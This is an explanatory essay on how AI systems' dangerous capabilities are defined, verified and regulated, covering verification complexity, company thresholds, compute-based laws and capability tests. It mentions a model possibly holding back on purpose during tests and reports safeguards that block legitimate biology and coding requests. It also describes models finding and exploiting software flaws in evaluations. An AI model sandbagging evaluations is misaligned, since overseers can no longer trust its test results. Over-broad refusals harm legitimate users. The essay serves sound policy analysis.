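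Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, showed that this difficulty affects antivirus software even when the virus is already known and has a limited length. He describes a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a mark that starts as "false". Each time the virus copies itself, it uses the counter to try the next combination of values, and it changes the mark to "true" if the combination satisfies the formula. With the formula above, the four generations go as follows:

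| Generation | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Mark after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | true |

Suppose a scanner finds a file that looks like the last generation with the mark set to "true". The file is a real descendant of the virus only if some combination satisfied the formula. A scanner that could always tell real descendants from lookalikes would therefore solve satisfiability, so reliable identification is NP-complete.

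Spinellis adds that antivirus software doesn't have to be this precise. A scanner could ignore the mark and flag every file with this general structure. It would be fast, and its only false alarms would be lookalikes that aren't descendants, which hardly anyone would mind.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete too, for networks whose units pass on 0 instead of a negative number. A tiny network shows the connection. Let its inputs be 0 for false and 1 for true. The first unit computes

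a = max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁),

which is 1 if both inputs are 0 and otherwise 0. The second unit computes

output = max(0, 1 − a − x₀).

The network outputs 1 if x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1, and 0 for the other three combinations, so it outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Longer formulas translate into larger networks in the same way. An algorithm that could quickly determine whether some input makes a given network output 1 could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

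NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and it doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary text is one of them. A verifier may find shortcuts in a particular network that don't exist in general. But someone could use cryptography to make a network hard to check on purpose. A verifier also needs a mathematical statement of what to look for, such as "no input makes this unit output 1", rather than an informal one such as "this model cannot help anyone make a weapon".

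### Error rates and restricted programs

These theorems don't imply a minimum average error rate for detectors, as Amer and colleagues show with a simple construction. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some finite set of strings covers, say, 99.9% of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted strings in that set never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists even if the policy is undecidable, although no algorithm can build one for every set and every policy.

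An average can still hide a serious weakness, because attackers choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attack succeeds, and λ is the minimum damage from each success. If, hypothetically, 1 use in 10,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however rarely the filter makes a mistake with ordinary users.

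The theorems also allow perfect safety for restricted kinds of programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. It also rejects some safe programs, but programmers can rewrite them in a form it accepts. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires the programmer to supply a proof of safety with the program. The computer then only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

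Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions for superintelligence. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty would need a fully general programming language and information about the whole world. The machine as a whole may need both, but it doesn't follow that everything it produces does. Its operators could leave the machine's internal computation unrestricted and still require any code it writes for a hospital's computers to pass a strict verifier.

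A strict verifier can reject harmless programs as well as harmful ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with very small machines, which can be classified exactly. A crude rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation never let a harmful one through. It admitted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Many of the machines it rejected would never have reached the forbidden operation, and a more careful verifier could have admitted them.

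## Why is a dangerous capability hard to define?

The gatekeepers and verifiers in the previous section were easier to design because the forbidden operation was already specified. Nobody can specify such an operation for "could help someone make a biological weapon". To look for that capability, an evaluator first has to turn the concern into a task that a model can pass or fail, and people who share the concern may still disagree about the task.

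### From a harm to a score

Defining a dangerous capability involves choosing five things: a harm, an actor who might cause it, an obstacle that stops the actor now, a task that stands in for the obstacle, and a result that counts as reaching the danger threshold. The table shows these choices for two capabilities, based on assessments that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

| Choice | Cyber | Biology |
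|---|---|---|
| Harm | Attacks on many critical computer systems | Release of a new kind of biological weapon |
| Actor | A malicious user, or the model acting on its own | A well-resourced team without world-leading specialists |
| Obstacle | Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and turning them into attacks | Recruiting one of the few people with the right expertise |
| Task | Attack a well-defended browser and operating system | Plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease |
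| Result that counts | Working attacks on "many" such systems without human help | The model can do the specialist's job |

Every row involves judgement. For the harm, someone has to decide how severe it must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To make the main list, a capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be one that people couldn't already cause in the same way with the tools of 2021. Help with nuclear weapons is on a secondary list of capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so a model could become extremely persuasive without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

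The choice of actor matters because actors start with different resources. Musheno's guide for CSIS compares a harm to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder for reaching it. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs, such as staff, money and laboratories, while a novice has hardly any. The same help from a model might therefore be enough for the state to cause the harm but fall far short for the novice. For example, a novice who learns from a model how uranium is enriched still has no centrifuges.

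It's also easy to define a dangerous capability around the wrong obstacle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Mythos 5 describes a trial in which five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high help with most steps but the least help with acquisition and production, and every plan still had critical gaps. If production is what stops attackers, the model's help with other steps matters less than it seems.

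A test for a dangerous capability has to use a safe task, which always differs from the dangerous one. In Anthropic's crop exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

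Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is some evidence for that, but every team used the model, so we can't tell how large the advantage would have been without it. With only six teams, the result could also be due to chance. If all six had been equally good, two generalist teams would still have come out on top in one exercise out of five.

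Finally, somebody has to choose a threshold score, and a model can fall below it because of how it writes. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the first and 0.77 on the second, where two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5 is worse at virology. Its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks.

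### Tripwires

Companies began publishing thresholds like these in late 2023, mostly without explaining how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the think tank Carnegie, Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply some of the reasoning. He calls a capability a tripwire if it triggers costly precautions under a rule such as "if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't get it to do so". The developer has to wait until the precautions are ready.

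Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly cause enormous damage, meaning a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. He settled on six, of which two concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned cyber attacks, and the other two were persuasion and the automation of AI research.

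His most useful idea was the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could run in practice. For example, a limit eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory project as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but it gives cheaper tests a purpose. If passing the hard test requires the ability to pass an easier one, a model that fails the easier test is probably safe in that respect, though passing it shows much less.

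Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a model may well be dangerous once it passes the hardest practical test, since they have no better way to find out. He calls his list a sketch and accepts that judgement calls will always play a large part. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How the wording decides the verdict

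OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Remove bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
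| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody needs to guide it | Exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or nobody | "Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole process itself |
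| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" them make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first at that level.

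Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test might have got into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

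A strict reader might say that one browser and one operating system aren't "many hardened real-world critical systems". But critical systems of all kinds run on browsers and operating systems, and OpenAI may have evidence that it hasn't published. The verdict seems reasonable to me as a precaution, though it depends on a generous reading of "many".

Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. Yet it thinks that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it would probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. CB-2 requires the model to *substitute* for rare experts, and Anthropic found Mythos 5 too weak at original ideas and strategic judgement to do that. For instance, it sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway.

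If CB-2 used the words "significantly help", as CB-1 does, Mythos 5 would seem to cross the threshold by Anthropic's own description. OpenAI's wording for biology might also give a different result, depending on whether "enable an expert" means making a project possible or just making it more likely to succeed.

Anthropic's stricter wording is defensible because experts get significant help from tools like search engines and statistics software, so a threshold based on helping experts could cover many harmless tools. But the stricter wording would miss a model that doubled an expert team's chance of success without being able to replace any of its members, and such a model would be very dangerous.

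Whether a model counts as having a dangerous capability depends as much on the burden of proof as on the wording of the definition. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5 has CB-1 capabilities, so it treats the model as having them. It also finds CB-2 a difficult call, but concludes that the model falls short. A rule requiring companies to assume a model has any capability they cannot rule out might have reversed the CB-2 conclusion on the same evidence.

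In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it notes that the verdict relies mostly on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not having anyone outside the company check the claim.

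*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally to companies deciding for themselves what is safe enough. Companies can also change the thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. OpenAI may have good reasons to revise a policy that dates back to 2023, but a marker is less useful if the people it constrains can redefine it.

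### The same skill for attack and defence

A person who can find a flaw in a browser can exploit it or report it. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

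Dual use makes "dangerous capability" seem like a strange category. If the same skill protects hospitals and helps people attack them, it isn't obvious that a model with the skill makes the world more dangerous. Karnofsky thinks AI could be at least as useful for defence as for attack, but he worries that a flood of new flaws might overwhelm defenders. They have to write fixes and get them installed, while an attacker needs only one system that nobody has fixed yet. Attackers could therefore have the advantage for a year or two, even if AI favours defenders in the long run.

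Fraud is another case where defenders may catch up. Karnofsky suggests that banks might respond to early AI-assisted scams by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the damage grows too large. Whether a model's skill at deception counts as a *catastrophic* capability then depends on how quickly banks react, and nobody could learn that by examining the model.

One reply is to separate the two questions. Evaluators can measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws, and someone else can decide who should have access to it. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which it gave only to vetted partners. It released the same weights to the public as Fable 5, with added classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's own apps send these requests to an older model.

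A scanner that looked only at the weights would correctly return the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because their underlying capability is the same. The models differ in what a user can get out of that capability.

Restricting access also hinders people with good intentions, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggers the switch to the older model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security. So dual use doesn't stop anyone from measuring a capability, but it makes acting on the result disruptive for legitimate users.

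### What the model is combined with

OpenAI's definition of the Critical cyber level refers to a "tool-augmented model", so the threshold applies to a model together with its tools. A model without tools might know how to test software for flaws but be unable to run it. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from a version with special access for security work, not the default one.

Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on the user. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more scientific expertise and more skill at using the model, and that its performance dropped quickly when users steered it badly. CSIS describes a similar dependence in a recent project that used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers made and tested nearly 300 of the designs and got 16 working viruses. The project needed specially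 trained models, a DNA synthesis service and a laboratory full of experts, so its success is little evidence of what a novice could do with the same models.

A model's apparent effect can depend heavily on the task used to measure it. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34% with the model. That is a large effect on writing a protocol, but it doesn't show that the model helps people carry one out.

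In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models did, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

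This is good evidence that a model can help with a written plan without making the physical work much easier. Cell cultures die for reasons that a novice may not notice, let alone describe in a prompt. An evaluator who tested only written protocols would have concluded that the models removed an obstacle, but would have missed a harder one that remained.

But the trial is weaker evidence that the models had *no* effect. Only about four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, and a task that almost everyone fails is poorly suited to detecting moderate help. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a model to about 6 points better. The upper end would mean that models nearly doubled the success rate.

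The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show whether Mythos 5 or Astra would help novices more. It does give some reason to expect that better answers to biology questions will be slow to produce laboratory success. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so Anthropic's decision to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities rests on expert testing and precaution.

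### Can dangerous skill be separated from general skill?

A dangerous capability might just be general ability applied to a harmful task, rather than something distinct that a model has or lacks, as I have assumed so far. In that case, there would be no separate capability for a marker to indicate.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) provides some early evidence that dangerous knowledge tends to increase with general capability. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general capability. One test, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Models with higher general capability tended to score higher on WMDP, so a developer could have predicted much of a model's score from its general capability.

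The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base shared safety limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On a test set from OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. In November 2026, Pachocki wrote that "transformative capabilities" in cyber security and mathematics emerged in newer models once log-perplexity had dropped below 0.8.

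If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 45%. These seemingly small changes in a very general skill accompanied large changes in what the models could do to other people's computers.

Pachocki admits that perplexity doesn't map directly onto particular tasks, and that letting a model reason step by step can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. Like limits on training compute, his proposal appeals to anyone who has given up on defining dangerous capabilities one by one.

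However, these are only correlations, and they don't show that the capabilities are inseparable. Developers have mostly trained larger models on more of the same sort of text, so knowledge of poetry and knowledge of pathogens have both increased. To find out whether a model can have one without the other, someone has to train a model differently.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

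So at least some dangerous *knowledge* can be separated from general ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found something similar using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the method worked better as the models got bigger. On medicine, their largest filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. That weakens the objection that filtering works only on small models, though even their largest models were far smaller than Mythos 5 or Astra.

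A better objection is that knowledge is only part of a capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so giving one a search engine might undo much of the benefit of filtering. A capable enough model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which nobody wants to filter out.

Dangerous cyber skills are probably harder to separate from useful ones than dangerous biological knowledge is. A developer can remove papers about particular pathogens from the training data and keep most of the life sciences. But training a model to repair software also teaches it much of what it needs to break in, and a model that can't recognise when a program handles its memory unsafely will be a worse programmer. Companies work hard to make their models good programmers, and CSIS notes that training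 favours skills like coding because a computer can easily check the results.

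## Can training compute serve as the marker?

Laws in the EU and three American states single out a model if its training compute, the total number of operations in its training, exceeds a set threshold. This lets lawmakers avoid defining each dangerous capability. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic steps on numbers that can have a fractional part.

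### Estimating the total

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from how training works. To predict a token, the network performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more.

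A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same text takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so only the larger model exceeds it.

The larger model took 1.7 times as much compute and will probably be somewhat better at most things, including some dangerous ones. But capabilities don't jump at 10²⁵. With this much text, a model crosses that line at about 111 billion parameters, and nobody expects a model with 112 billion to have a dangerous skill that one with 110 billion lacks. The 70-billion-parameter model could also cross the line without growing, if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

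The formula also has no term for what the text is about, so counting operations would not distinguish the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* from the unfiltered ones.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of full speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

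### Why lawmakers chose compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present.

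A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can predict the total compute months before there is a finished model to test. Compute is also harder to hide than an algorithm or a dataset. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as detectable and quantifiable, and says governments can keep it from particular people, partly because so few companies make the chips.

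Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and the *Safetywashing* results suggest that more capable models tend to know more about weapons. Inferring danger from compute therefore means inferring general capability from compute, then dangerous capability from general capability, and either inference can be wrong.

### The rules

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments, keeps this number. Providers of these models have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

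A developer can rebut the presumption. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will, and it can argue in the notification that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the line, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and end if the Commission accepts the argument.

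The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The American laws set a higher threshold and are less flexible. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. If the company's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety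 framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definitions. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

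| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, rebuttable | None | The Commission can enforce it with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

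Revenue indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to what its model can do. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model well above 10²⁶ and still avoid the heavier duties in all three states.

In California, the training-compute threshold mainly determines which developers have to look for dangerous capabilities. The large developers then set their own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability, which leaves room for judgement.

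### A filter or a mistake?

The best-known defence of this approach is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study. Other tools, such as capability tests, then determine what a developer has to do.

A filter of this kind can tolerate false positives, because closer study can clear a harmless model. The Commission's guidelines give an example, although it concerns the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for counting as a general-purpose model. A model that only transcribes speech might take 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose, since it can do nothing else well. False negatives are worse, because nobody has to study a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The defence of the filter therefore depends on such models being rare.

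The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). This is a stronger objection to the state laws than to the EU's, because the Commission can add a model that the threshold missed. But the Commission first has to find out by some means other than compute that the model is dangerous.

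California's legislature anticipated part of Hooker's objection. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill excluded models below the compute line and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department now recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

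### More capability from less training

GPT-5 is a prominent counterexample to the idea that better models take more compute. By September 2025, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI has not published either total, but if the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

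The likely explanation is that OpenAI got more out of post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to do things like reason through problems. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from such techniques, although more compute in the initial training still helps. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. So GPT-5 shows that ranking two models by training compute can put them in the wrong order, even when they come from the same company, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

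A slower problem is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. The rate is still disputed, despite estimates in December 2025 by Ho and colleagues and by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers change algorithms, data and post-training together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

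The exact rate matters a great deal for a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table shows, for two possible rates, how much compute a later developer would need to reproduce that capability.

| Years later | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
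| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

At the slower rate, the compute needed for the capability stays above the EU's threshold for two years. After three years at the faster rate, it would be no more than the Commission expects for a basic general-purpose model.

Heim and Koessler discuss an alternative measure, "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. If a new method achieves with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP what an old one achieved with 10²⁵, the new model counts as having used 10²⁵. This would fix the problem in principle, but somebody would have to measure the improvement, which might be large for mathematics and small for biology. Lawmakers chose compute because it was easy to count, and they would lose that advantage with effective compute.

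Efficiency gains also expose a problem with the EU's definition. The EU defines "high impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may no longer have them in 2027. But if the model could help somebody make a weapon in 2024, it will still be able to in 2027. A regulator who raised the compute threshold to keep up with the frontier would be following the definition, but would exclude older models that are as dangerous as they were before.

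### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is a more direct way to get a capable model with little compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below both thresholds, even if the teacher needed a hundred times as much.

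The state laws count the compute a developer uses for later changes to a model toward that model's total, but they don't mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model. New York's original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so to match California, New York gave up a rule that addressed one of the threshold's main gaps.

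The old clause would also have caught harmless students, since a student may learn to summarise documents without learning the teacher's hacking skills. But its false positives would have been limited to models whose teachers were dangerous enough to justify a check, and a dangerous teacher is a better reason for suspicion than a count of operations.

A threshold that covers only the largest models could still give warning that a capability exists before it spreads to smaller ones. Distilled models come after their teachers, and open models, whose weights anyone can download, tend to lag behind the best closed ones. The warning helps only if regulators act on it during that lag, because they cannot recall an open model once it has been released.

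Fine-tuning takes so little compute that it rarely triggers a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the usual amount at less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it with one pass over 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would take 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of that.

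### Compute spent on answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Researchers call this inference compute. A model can often do better with more of it, by reasoning longer or choosing the best of several attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of setting a threshold on training compute, because a user could make a model below the threshold perform as well as one above it.

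The paper notes, however, that the gains from extra inference compute tend to level off until researchers find better ways to use it. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. But the paper also reproduces a chart in which performance kept improving as compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

Adding inference to the legal total would not work well, because even a very long answer to one problem would barely change it. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Generating 10 million tokens on one hard problem would take 10,000 times as much, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is still less than a four-millionth of the model's training compute.

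If the law counted all of a model's use instead, the total would eventually exceed the training compute for any popular model, even one used mostly for harmless tasks such as writing birthday messages. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A regulator can't know before release how people will use a model.

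### Would a lower line help?

A lower threshold would catch more of the efficient and distilled models, but it would also produce more false positives. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 there will be 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵. Lowering the American threshold of 10²⁶ to the European one of 10²⁵ would therefore roughly double the number of models to check. That seems manageable if the check is a first look, but less so if each model needs months of work by biologists and hackers.

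The benefit would also be temporary. Lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for about two years of progress if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, and for one year if it falls tenfold.

The number of models above the threshold grows even if the threshold stays fixed. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Article 51 requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary, and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because smaller training runs become dangerous, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it because more ordinary models exceed it.

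No practical compute threshold would catch fine-tuning on 1,000 examples or letting a model think for longer. Judging the dangers these create requires testing what the original model could do with some extra training or thinking time.

Lower compute thresholds for particular fields look more promising. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a threshold of only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The state laws have no such lower threshold. They cover only models with broad training data and general abilities, so they would exclude a specialist model for designing viruses, however much compute was used to train it.

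## What do capability tests show, and what can they miss?

A capability test gives a model a task that requires a dangerous ability and measures how well the model does. If the model breaks into a test network, it has the skill to do so, however much compute its training took. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have had the wrong tools, run out of time, been unlucky or held back on purpose.

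### From task to verdict

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a practice network called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company's computer systems. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives the results for an Anthropic model that came out before Mythos 5. The test followed the usual stages:

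1. Choose a task that stands in for the harm. AISI wanted a long attack because its shorter exercises test one skill at a time.
2. Supply instructions and tools. Mythos Preview had access to the network and explicit directions to attack it.
3. Elicit the model's best performance. Among other things, this means giving it enough room to work, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.
4. Repeat the task, because a model's output varies from run to run. AISI made ten attempts.
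5. Score the attempts. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of them and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.
6. Compare the result with a threshold. AISI set no pass mark, but concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in.

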